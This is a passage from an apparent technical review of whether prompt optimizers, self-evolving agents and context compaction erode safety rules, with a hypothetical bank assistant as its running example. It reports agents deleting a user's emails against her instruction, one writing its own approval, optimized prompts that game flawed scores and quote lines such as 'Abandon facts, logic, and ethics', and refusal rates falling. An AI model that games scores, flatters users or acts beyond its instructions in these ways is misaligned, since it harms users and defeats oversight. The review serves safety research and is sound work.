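These results are fair evidence that optimizers don't readily erode a rule when doing so wouldn't improve the score. They are weaker evidence about what would happen to R3 at the bank. Han and Kim's training and validation questions were all answerable, so encouraging guesses on unanswerable questions couldn't raise a prompt's score. In the earlier calculation for the bank, the scored questions included six where guessing would raise the score. Each of Han and Kim's runs also explored at most ten distinct prompts, so the optimizer had few chances to alter or drop a sentence.

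The study could also have missed moderate damage. Han and Kim estimate that they could reliably detect net regressions of about 15 points or more, whereas the bank wants a margin of 1 point on share tips. They used only one task model and didn't run the replication they had planned with another.

Abstention is the closest thing to a refusal rule in the experiment, but the model abstains because it lacks information, and nobody is pressing it to answer. A refusal rule has to hold when the model could answer and the customer wants it to.

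### Changes that the average hides

Comparing replies item by item, as Han and Kim did for constraints, is also useful for the target metric. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) built an optimizer that records which answers each rewrite changes from wrong to right and which from right to wrong. They ran it on five benchmarks, with GPT-5 proposing the rewrites and two older, small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, performing the tasks.

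In one run on a legal benchmark about hearsay, eight of the 49 answers changed from wrong to right and nine changed from right to wrong. The number of correct answers fell by only one, even though 17 outcomes had changed. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change.

IFBench is the benchmark most like a test of constraints, because it counts a reply as correct only if it meets every requirement on its form. With GPT-4.1 Mini, 12 replies became compliant and two stopped being compliant. With GPT-4o-mini, six became compliant and four stopped. A developer who looked only at GPT-4o-mini's score would see a net gain of two replies out of 42 and miss the four that stopped complying.

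Mitra and Mahmud found that outcomes also varied when they evaluated an unchanged prompt again, so their counts of these changes overstate the effect of the rewrites. They used one random seed and test sets of 30 to 66 questions, so the individual figures are rough.

The prompts in this study had five fixed sections, including one headed "Constraints". In all seven runs outside MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the first rewrite changed that section. The constraints were about the task, such as the range an answer must fall in, so the edits may well have been harmless. But a developer can't assume that an optimizer will leave rules unchanged just because they have their own heading.

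Mitra and Mahmud also show that gains can shrink on new questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions, which the proposer could see, and by 5.2 points on the test questions, which it could not. Test accuracy fell in three of the 12 runs where validation accuracy rose. The same would probably happen with compliance tests. If the bank let an optimizer see its test conversations about transfers, compliance with R2 would look better on those conversations than on new ones.

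Their privacy benchmark, the same one on which GEPA expanded its rules about personal information, has a subtler problem. Mitra and Mahmud counted a reply as correct if

(quality + 1 − leakage) / 2 ≥ 0.7,

where quality and leakage both run from 0 to 1. A reply of perfect quality therefore passes even when the request to the outside model contained 60% of the user's private details. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of passes rose from 44.7% to 71.1% and no reply that had passed before failed afterwards. That sounds like an improvement with no cost, but some requests could have leaked more than before and still passed. An item-by-item comparison can only detect a broken constraint if each item's verdict is about that constraint.

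One part of the study suggests a simple way to limit the unintended effects of edits. In later rounds, Mitra and Mahmud told the proposer which answers its previous edit had fixed and which it had broken. In a small experiment on the hearsay benchmark, an average of 3.1 training outcomes changed per round with this feedback, compared with 5.2 without it. Test accuracy fell by about the same amount either way, so the feedback made behaviour steadier but did not improve the answers.

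### Added text that weakens refusals

An optimizer can also weaken refusals without editing any rule, because the text it adds elsewhere changes how the model behaves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve with experience. One of them, SE-Agent, distils strategies from its past attempts at programming tasks and adds them to the text the model reads for each new task. The model stays the same, so the process resembles prompt optimization scored by success at programming.

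Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of software repairs and then tested it with requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had collected any strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that ended in a successful attack rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests that the agent no longer refused still failed as attacks.

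Unlike Han and Kim's experiment, this one measures refusal of harmful requests directly, and the drop in refusals is very large. It has two weaknesses as evidence about refusal rules in prompts. First, the refusals came from the model's training, so there was no written rule for the new text to weaken or contradict. Second, Shao and colleagues compared the agent with its strategies to the agent without any, so the comparison doesn't show whether the content of the strategies mattered. Any long passage of programming advice might have made the model treat the next request as another programming task.

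Shao and colleagues also report that evolving workflows reduced safety. They tested AFlow, which uses task results to guide a search over workflows written as code. This is close to optimizing a prompt program, where the order of the calls can change along with the wording.

These results give the bank a reason to test R1 under the complete optimized prompt. Checking only R1's own sentence, or running the model with only the safety section, would miss any effect of a new page of advice about answering quickly and helpfully.

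### When the score measures the constraint

Scoring a constraint rewards the optimizer for keeping it, but the optimizer may then meet the check in ways the developer did not intend. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) examined this in *PrefPO*, using 148 instruction-following prompts on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 tries. Each prompt set its own requirements, such as a minimum number of sentences, and the optimizer rewrote the prompt so that the model would meet them more often. The paper compares TextGrad with its own optimizer, also called PrefPO, in which a language model compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria and the optimizer rewrites the prompt whose output lost.

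The model met every requirement in all 20 tries on 84.5% of the tasks with TextGrad's prompts and on 82.4% with PrefPO's.

But many of the rewritten prompts changed the requirements themselves. One turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65". Others lowered a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that the original had allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. An LLM judge found it in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. The difference between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate. Both are uncertain because the judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts, and Singhal and colleagues did not have people check its verdicts.

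These examples all make a rule stricter. A text of exactly 65 sentences also has at least 50, so any text that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one. In the compiler terms introduced earlier, the change is a refinement, and a one-way test of preservation would pass it. The stricter rule makes responses worse in ways the score doesn't measure, such as when the model has to pad an essay to reach 65 sentences.

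An optimizer could do the same to a refusal rule. If the bank's score penalized share tips, an optimizer could raise the score by adding an instruction to refuse any question that mentions shares. The bank's table includes a row of harmless questions to catch this.

TextGrad's rewritten prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, and PrefPO's averaged 4.7 times. In one example, TextGrad's prompt was about 4,000 characters long and PrefPO's was 350, and both passed every time. Long prompts are harder to review because one altered number is easy to miss among thousands of characters. When Singhal and colleagues told PrefPO's rewriting model to make minimal changes, the average length fell to 2.2 times the original and the judge flagged 31% of prompts, but the share of tasks with a perfect record also fell, to 75.7%.

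All of these requirements were about form, and a program could check most of them against a number or a word list. Few refusal rules are like that. An optimizer working on "refuse to say which shares to buy" would have to satisfy a judge's interpretation of the rule. This probably gives the optimizer more ways to game the rule, but PrefPO's experiments don't test this.

### When breaking the constraint earns points

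In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll had GEPA optimize prompts against deliberately flawed scores. They built three settings in which a model could reward hack, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the task properly. They measured both the flawed score that GEPA tried to raise and a "true" score that reflected what a developer would want.

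The first setting, Hinted MMLU, used multiple-choice questions. Half of them came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and on those the model scored only by giving that answer. In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, for example that streetlights were watching them. The model scored by agreeing with users whose history showed uncritical trust in AI, and by giving a sensible answer to those whose history showed scepticism. Word Chain asked the model to link two words through common phrases and to list reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge read the whole reply, so the model risked losing points by admitting flaws.

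Word Chain is the setting most like the bank's because its score penalized the model for including an honest list of doubts, much as the bank's metric penalizes caveats such as "the documents do not cover this".

The task model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the proposers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The table quotes from some of the highest-scoring prompts. The last column shows how often the model exploited the flaw when it could.

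| Setting | What the flawed score rewarded | A line from an optimized prompt | Exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (hint from the user) | The hinted wrong answer | "Abandon facts, logic, and ethics to support this option." | 96% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Agreement with trusting users | "The user's intuition is correct" | 92% |
| Word Chain | No admission of flaws | "Never say "Invalid" or express doubt about your own answer." | 92% |

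Anyone who read these prompts would notice the problem. But the prompts came from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the proposer for strategies that exploit the score. They did this because the proposers seemed to avoid suggesting such strategies, probably because of their own safety training.

Runs of GEPA without that request better indicate what happens in ordinary use. In Hinted MMLU, their prompts stated the bad strategy about as often as those from runs with the request. In the other two settings, GEPA found the strategy much less often, and only one run in each led the model to exploit the flaw more than 60% of the time. For the Word Chain run, an LLM judge recognized the strategy in the prompt in 32% of the cases where the model used it, compared with 93% for similar prompts from runs with the request. So when an optimizer finds a bad strategy without the request,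 its prompts may state the strategy less explicitly than the examples in the table.

Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same task model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the score, and had the judge read the model's written reasoning. In Word Chain, that reasoning revealed the strategy in only 1% of cases, far below even the 32% for optimized prompts. They had chosen settings in which the model needs no reasoning to exploit the flaw, so the comparison favors prompts. It still supports the useful point that a person can read an optimized prompt before deployment.

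In all runs, the proposer's instructions included a note that shorter instructions are better and a request to check whether existing instructions are "actually rewarded, and if not, change them". A proposer that followed this request would have reason to remove the bank's R2, which earns no reward.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that deliberately corrupted feedback can also steer an optimizer towards unsafe prompts.

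### Removing the bad instructions

Since the bad strategy was written down, Biddulph and Carroll could try deleting it. They had Gemini 3 Pro remove only the parts of each optimized prompt that would lead to exploitation. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, it removed the instructions to sort users by trust and agree with the trusting ones. It kept the instructions to show empathy, state that there is no scientific evidence and recommend professional help, which now applied to everyone.

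In all three settings, exploitation fell and the true score rose. Biddulph and Carroll give exact figures for Word Chain, where they also compared two versions of the clean-up. The cleaning model got a description of the specific strategy to look for in one version, and only a general definition of reward hacking in the other.

| Word Chain | True score | Exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0% |
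| Cleaned with a specific description | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Cleaned with a general definition | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The true score is the average of two parts, the quality of the word chain and whether the model honestly criticized it. Exploitation in this setting simply means that the honest criticism is missing, so the quality can be worked out from the table:

quality = 2 × true score − (1 − share exploited).

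This gives about 0.25 after GEPA and 0.23 after the specific clean-up, so the chains were nearly as good as before, and the true score rose because honest criticism returned. This roughly fits the claim that cleaning a prompt keeps its legitimate gains, though the figures are averages over few runs. However, exploitation fell by only about half in this setting.

The general definition barely helped. The cleaning model left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that every user message asked for a critique. Out of context, the line looks like a harmless preference for short replies. A reviewer at the bank would have the same trouble with "Reply with the rate only" unless R4 was on the list of rules to check. In the other two settings, where the bad strategy looks wrong to anyone, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

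Some prompts still encouraged bad behaviour after the explicit instruction was gone. One still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which led the model to copy the hinted answer from that script more often. Another still told the model to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would find these passages odd and remove them. That seems plausible for their short prompts, but less so for a system prompt of several thousand words.

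In an early version of Word Chain, GEPA's prompt told the model never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long. Each instruction is reasonable alone, but when no strong three-word chain existed, the model typically used a weak link and didn't mention that it was weak. The bank's R3 and the new instruction next to it, "Always give a definite answer", could similarly lead the assistant to guess and present the guess as if it came from the documents.

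A prompt's text can also look worse than the behaviour it produces. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the optimized prompts instructed the model to repeat an earlier wrong answer, but the user's message instructed it not to rely on its previous response, and the model often followed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's sentence in a short test with one such prompt, the flawed score rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

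Shortening the prompts kept the bad strategies because those strategies earned points. Biddulph and Carroll could cut prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the score, and the shorter versions stated the strategy as reliably as the full ones.

### Additions are easier to find than deletions

For the prompt to become unsafe in these experiments, GEPA mostly had to add something bad to it. Part of the bank's risk is that an optimizer may delete R1 or R3, which are already in the seed prompt, because it can score higher without them. A deletion is harder to notice because it leaves no suspicious sentence in the prompt.

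The early version of Word Chain suggests how this would look. Its request for self-criticism was milder, and the task model rarely criticized its own answers whatever the system prompt said. The optimizer therefore had no need to forbid criticism, and the optimized prompts didn't mention it. Biddulph and Carroll expect an optimized prompt to mention a rewarded bad behaviour only if the model would otherwise show it too rarely. If the bank's model readily recommends shares whenever no rule forbids it, an optimizer that drops R1 doesn't need to add an instruction to recommend them. The resulting prompt could pass a careful search for harmful instructions while the model still gave customers share tips.

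In Acharya and colleagues' stress test, which is closer to that situation, optimizers removed the clause that lowered their scores. A reviewer can detect such a removal by comparing the optimized prompt with the seed prompt, or by asking the assistant which shares to buy.

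## Experiments on constraints lost in automatic summaries

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. It builds up a long history of messages and tool results. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history approaches that limit, the software around the model replaces most of it with something shorter, a process developers call compaction, and the agent continues from there. Usually a model writes a summary, but *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) also tests mechanical methods that keep or drop entries by type, such as keeping every user message word for word.

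In compaction, as in prompt optimization, a model rewrites text containing rules, usually with no check that the rules are kept. Because a summary changes text mostly by leaving things out, researchers can also use it to measure directly what happens when a rule is missing.

### An instruction lost in an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that the agent deleted hundreds of her emails. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

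The lost instruction is probably at least part of the cause. But according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked the agent for suggestions and told it not to act until told to. The deletion tool had no approval step, so only that instruction protected the emails. Compaction happened once, when the history passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted histories five times, each time with a different neutral phrase such as "Keep going",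 which made 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%). These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 summaries.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of them, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool. The rest of the summary may have contributed. One summary, for example, had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. Restoring a rule doesn't remove text that conflicts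 with it. The same problem applies to the bank's R3 and the line "Always give a definite answer".

### Violations before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task starts with a rule, continues with harmless work and ends with a request for something the rule forbids, such as sending an email outside the company. Ordinary code checks the agent's final tool call for a violation. Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, which gave 189 episodes per condition and 1,323 in total.

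No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes overall. When they were never given the rule, they did what it forbids in 47% of episodes. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4%, and GLM-5.1 in none.

Chen deliberately asked for short summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

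For five of the models, an LLM judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the rule stayed in the summary and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These totals include episodes in which Chen tampered with the compaction. In a sample of 81 ordinary episodes, judged by majority vote of three models whose verdicts often differed, the violation rates were 0% and 40%.

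Chen's tasks always include a request that the rule forbids, though such requests may not come up in ordinary work. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) recorded no unsafe proposals in 90 trials and concluded that a missing policy doesn't by itself prove unsafe behaviour.

### Removing the rule and putting it back

The difference between 0% and 38% is a correlation, and summaries that lost the rule may have differed in other ways, for example because a weaker model wrote them. Conversation length is another possible cause, since a model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a Mistral model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while its compliance with three instructions to do something stayed at 93% or higher.

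Chen tested GLM-5.1 to distinguish between these explanations. The model never broke the rule when it could see the full history of about 5,900 tokens. Chen then gave it a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, violations returned to 0%. Only the rule differed between the two summaries, so its absence must have caused the violations.

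This is the strongest evidence in either study that losing a rule's text changes behaviour, but it comes from one model. The test also doesn't show that length is harmless at 100,000 tokens, because 5,900 tokens is short for an agent's history.

In a second test, Chen had three models write summaries, and each model then acted on the summaries from all three. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes per cell.

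| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed immune to compaction because it was working from its own summaries. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule in about half the episodes. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent, but the agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, although GLM's summaries kept it low for every agent.

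### Which rules disappear

Chen's nine tasks included five organizational rules, such as a spending limit of $100, and four norms that models often follow because of their training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the organizational rules by 50 points on average and violations of the trained norms by 6. Violations of the spending limit, which is similar to the bank's 500-euro threshold in R2, rose by 43 points. A safety test that uses only obviously harmful requests would miss most of this increase in violations.

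Where a rule is stored also strongly affects how often it is violated after compaction. Chen put the same organizational rules in different places and ran compaction with three models. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. They didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the software excluded from compaction. Santos-Grueiro replayed agents' histories and found a similar pattern. Rules in protected system or agent state survived, while rules stored as ordinary task history could disappear or lose force.

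The bank's rules would therefore be fairly safe from compaction if its software preserves the system prompt. An optimizer removes that protection because it rewrites the system prompt.

Chen's tasks are artificial and short. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied much longer programming tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. One benchmark asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.93. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely came back.

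The loss barely showed in the task scores, which were similar for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 whether the software compacted the history often or rarely. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizer keeps what an agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a rule against copying. They couldn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating they saw began before the first compaction.

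They also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 constraints from users. The next summary kept 81% of these constraints. It lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or change. If optimizers behave similarly, prohibitions such as R1 are more likely to be lost than descriptions of the task.

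### How much of a rule's effect survives

Wang and colleagues also ran a broader test with 15 constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They put each one in the first user message of a long history, usually 100,000 tokens, and then compacted the history. The histories came from chats, agents using tools and long research tasks.

On average, 17% of the constraints survived, with results from 0% to 98% across 24 combinations of method and type of history. Two of the eight methods didn't use a language model to write a summary, and they kept almost nothing. The average for model-written summaries alone is about 23%. The histories were also 182 times as long as the summaries on average. At 10,000 tokens, retention on the tool-use histories reached about 90%.

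To measure a constraint's effect on behaviour, Wang and colleagues asked a model to choose between a reply that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. They defined effective retention as

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_top − c_none).

Here c_comp is compliance after compaction, c_none is compliance with the full history when the constraint was never given, and c_top is compliance when the constraint directly follows the summary. An ER of 1 means the constraint kept its full effect, and 0 means it lost all effect. The table gives results for tool-use histories with gpt-oss-120b, using the better of its two summary prompts.

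| What the model had in its context | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% |
| Full history with the constraint at the start | 65.1% |
| Summary of that history | 60.7% |
| Summary followed by the constraint | 98.4% |

Effective retention is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. Subtracting the baseline matters because a model choosing at random between two replies would comply half the time.

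Compaction caused only part of that loss. The same formula gives only 36% for the full history, so most of the constraint's effect was gone before compaction. The constraint was 100,000 tokens back, and the model often ignored it. Compaction had a much larger effect in a second test, where the model could write freely and call tools. On six of the constraints, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% with the summary.

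### Keeping the rule out of the summary

Both studies tested remedies that keep the rules separate from the summary. Chen's method, constraint pinning, stores each rule outside the history and inserts it word for word after every compaction. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction. The pinned text took about 47 tokens.

Chen also tested whether pinning made the agents too restrictive by giving them permitted versions of the same actions, such as a purchase below the spending limit. The agents completed 99% of these with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in its original place. Pinning can't protect an expectation that nobody wrote down, because it requires a rule to quote.

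Wang and colleagues automated finding the rules. In their method, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list, which the software puts after the summary. The summarizer is unchanged. This method kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history, and raised compliance to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summarizer to preserve constraints helped less. On chats, where retention was lowest, that instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

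Some of the improvement in compliance probably comes from the list's position just before the next request, since the model complied more often with the list than with the full uncompacted history. A developer who protects a rule in an optimized prompt may not get the same gain if the rule stays in the middle of a long text.

### Compression into internal memory

Some systems compress text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model reads in place of words. The encoder that produces them learns to keep enough information to reconstruct the original text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests that have been compressed this way.

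The models refused less often in all four combinations of model and encoder. On 156 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 36.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 62.8% to 10.9% for one version of Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B had the smallest relative drop, from 97.4% to 85.9%. The models often gave harmful answers, so they had enough information to interpret the requests.

Nguyen and Lin examined two of the models and found that a pattern of internal activity that normally accompanies refusal collapsed when the request was given as vectors. Adding a correction to the vectors restored much of the refusal behaviour, so the models hadn't lost the ability to refuse.

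These are small, old models, and their refusals came from training rather than from a rule in a prompt. Prompt optimizers also produce ordinary text, so the same mechanism may not apply to them. The experiment is still a clear case of a safety behaviour being lost even though the text's content was preserved.

### What carries over to prompt optimizers

These loss rates don't transfer to prompt optimizers. A summarizer has to cut a long history to a few hundred words, whereas optimizers tend to make prompts longer. A summarizer also usually doesn't optimize for a score, so its losses are closer to drift than to selection, although Salle and colleagues show that they aren't evenly spread.

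This difference may shrink. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes an agent that learns when and how to compact its history from rewards for final task success. Summaries produced this way are subject to some of the same pressure as optimized prompts, though AutoCompact leaves the original task text unchanged.

The method of removing a rule and putting it back does transfer. The bank could test R2 under four prompts. All four counts below are invented, and the first and third repeat the earlier example.

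| Prompt | R2 broken, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| p | 1 |
| p with R2 removed | 30 |
| p' | 23 |
| p' with the original R2 put back | 2 |

The last two rows show that weakening R2 caused nearly all the new violations, so restoring the sentence would fix them. If violations had stayed near 23, something else in p' would be the cause. The second row gives the baseline for effective retention. Compliance is 99% under p, 77% under p' and 70% without the rule, so p' keeps (77 − 70) / (99 − 70), or about 24%, of R2's effect. The measure becomes unreliable when the model complies almost as often without the rule as with it, because the denominator is close to zero.

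R3 needs a different edit because its sentence is still in p'. The bank would have to remove the new line, "Always give a definite answer", and see whether the assistant starts abstaining again.

However, a suspicious line in p' may matter even if removing it changes nothing, because other text in the prompt may have the same effect. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the reverse problem, in which summaries add restrictions or approvals that nobody gave. In one test, Chu replaced invented restrictions with neutral filler and reran the agent. It still asked for unnecessary confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 before, a difference that could easily be chance. Rewriting the sentence to state the true permission stopped most of the requests. Chu also edited unrelated sentences as a control, and a tester should do the same to check that editing alone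 doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Swapping summarizers and agents, as Chen did, would help a developer decide whether to replace the proposer or the task model. The swap takes more work with an optimizer, because the task model's scores affect which prompts the optimizer keeps. With two proposers and two task models, the bank would need to run the optimization four times and then test each of the four resulting prompts on both task models.

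## Proof: translation validation and the parts of a prompt it can cover

An optimizing compiler works roughly like a prompt optimizer. It rewrites code to improve something measurable, usually speed, and is supposed to leave everything else unchanged. One way to trust it is to prove the compiler correct once, as Leroy did for a C compiler. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, objected that such a proof is extremely complex and that every revision of the compiler requires redoing it. They proposed that after each run, a separate program should instead compare the output with the input and try to prove that this output is faithful.

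Translation validation is attractive for prompt optimizers because nobody can prove that a language model will always rewrite prompts faithfully. Checking a single pair, an original prompt p and its rewrite p', would not require such a proof.

### How the proof works

Pnueli and colleagues demonstrated the method on a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. Their validator goes through four steps:

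1. It gives both programs a formal meaning in the same framework. Each becomes a set of variables, a condition on the starting state and a rule for which state may follow which.
2. It builds a mapping f from states of the target program (the output) to states of the source program (the input). The C code takes several small steps for each step of the SIGNAL program, so f compares the variables only at one line near the end of the main loop, where they should agree.
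3. It writes down the proof obligations, which are the statements that must hold for the output to be faithful.
4. It tries to prove them automatically. If it succeeds, it produces a proof that a small, simple checker can verify again. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

The two main obligations, for all states s and s' that the target can reach, are

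start_target(s) ⇒ start_source(f(s))

step_target(s, s') ⇒ step_source(f(s), f(s')).

If the target's starting state matches one the source permits, and each of its steps matches a step the source permits, then by induction its whole run matches a run the source permits.

Finding f is the difficult part. Pnueli and colleagues believed no algorithm could do this for arbitrary pairs of programs. Their algorithm works because the SIGNAL compiler always produces a loop with the same five stages, so the validator can use that structure to find f.

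In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) extended the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler, without changing the compiler. His validator compares the program before and after each optimization pass. Each pass changes the program in a limited way, so simple heuristics are usually enough to match the corresponding parts. Compilation took four times as long, and for some optimizations the validator raised false alarms on about 10% of functions. Some false alarms are unavoidable because no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

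### Refinement and undefined behaviour

Like Leroy, Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, ask for refinement and not exact equivalence. Write B(P, x) for the set of results that program P could produce on input x. The target refines the source if

B(target, x) ⊆ B(source, x) for every input x.

The target may therefore drop some of the source's possible results but may not add any.

Programming languages also leave some operations undefined, such as division by zero in C, and any result is allowed when a program performs one. If the source does this on input x, B(source, x) contains every possible result, so the target may do anything on that input.

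For example, suppose a function returns whether x + 1 is greater than x, where x is a whole number from −128 to 127, and an optimizer replaces the function body with "return true". The validator looks for a counterexample, which is an x on which the new function returns something the old one could not. To find one, it uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

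If the language defines addition to wrap around, so that 127 + 1 gives −128, the solver returns x = 127 as a counterexample, because the old function returns false there and the new one returns true. If the language leaves overflow undefined, as C does for ordinary signed integers, the old function permits any result at 127, so the solver proves that no counterexample exists and the rewrite is correct. The validator therefore can't judge even this one-line rewrite until someone has defined what the language's operations mean.

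### What Alive2 found

Alive2 is a validator for LLVM, the compiler framework behind many C, C++, Swift and Rust programs. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran it on LLVM's own test suite, where about 36,000 functions test rewrites of this kind. It detected 121 violations of refinement. In 43 of them, an optimization was wrong only when a value was undefined. Another 15 came from bugs in Alive2 itself or from tests designed to fail under an outside tool. The team reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication.

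These tests had seldom failed before. They mostly compare the compiler's output with expected text, which is much weaker than checking what the output does. The key-phrase search in Han and Kim's experiments has the same weakness.

Alive2 has since become part of ordinary compiler work. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alive2 has found hundreds of bugs in LLVM's optimizations and that more than 1,300 changes to LLVM cite it. The paper also reports that extending Alive2 to the stage that produces code for ARM processors found 46 previously unknown bugs.

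Alive2's proofs are limited even for code. It unrolls each loop only a fixed number of times, so it can miss an error that appears in a later iteration. When Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 known bugs, it found 29. They also ran it on about 12,200 pairs of functions from the database program SQLite, each pair showing a function before and after LLVM changed it. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct and found 38 violations. For most of the remaining pairs, it either ran out of time or didn't support a feature they used. Coverage can be much higher for other optimizers. Tate, Stepp and colleagues (2011), in *Equality Saturation*, validated 98% of the runs of a Java optimizer by repeatedly applying known equalities such as a × 0 = 0, and found a bug in the remaining 2%.

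The finding most relevant to prompts is that LLVM's manual, which is written in English, was vague about how one instruction treats undefined values. The manual allowed at least five readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, which led LLVM to miscompile real programs. Lopes and colleagues had to get the developers to agree on one meaning before anyone could judge whether the compiler was correct. A system prompt has only its English text, with no agreed definition to check against.

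### Where the premises fail for prompts

A proof of this kind needs a formal meaning for both texts, an interpreter that behaves the same way every time, a relation that a program can check, and a checker that never accepts a false proof.

English sentences have no agreed formal meaning, so a solver cannot reason about an instruction like "Confirm large transfers". Instructions also have no equalities like a × 0 = 0. Even a faithful paraphrase can change how often a model complies, as happened with the four wordings of one coding policy.

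The effect of a prompt also depends on the task model that interprets it, whereas a processor executes an instruction according to its published specification. Schnabel and Neville scored the same 24 candidate prompts on several models and found only a weak correlation between the models' scores. Those models are old, but a bank that changes its task model still can't assume that two prompts will keep their ranking.

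A subtler problem arises because a task model that picks its words partly at random gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so the set of replies it *could* produce is almost the same under any two prompts. By the definition above, p' would refine p even if the optimizer had deleted all five of the bank's rules, because the assistant could have given a share tip under p too. A useful definition has to use probabilities, as the violation rate does.

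Removing the randomness would make the model a fixed mathematical function, so one could in principle try to prove facts about it. Such a proof looks out of reach for now, because Alive2 timed out on 2,102 pairs of functions from a database program, and a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word.

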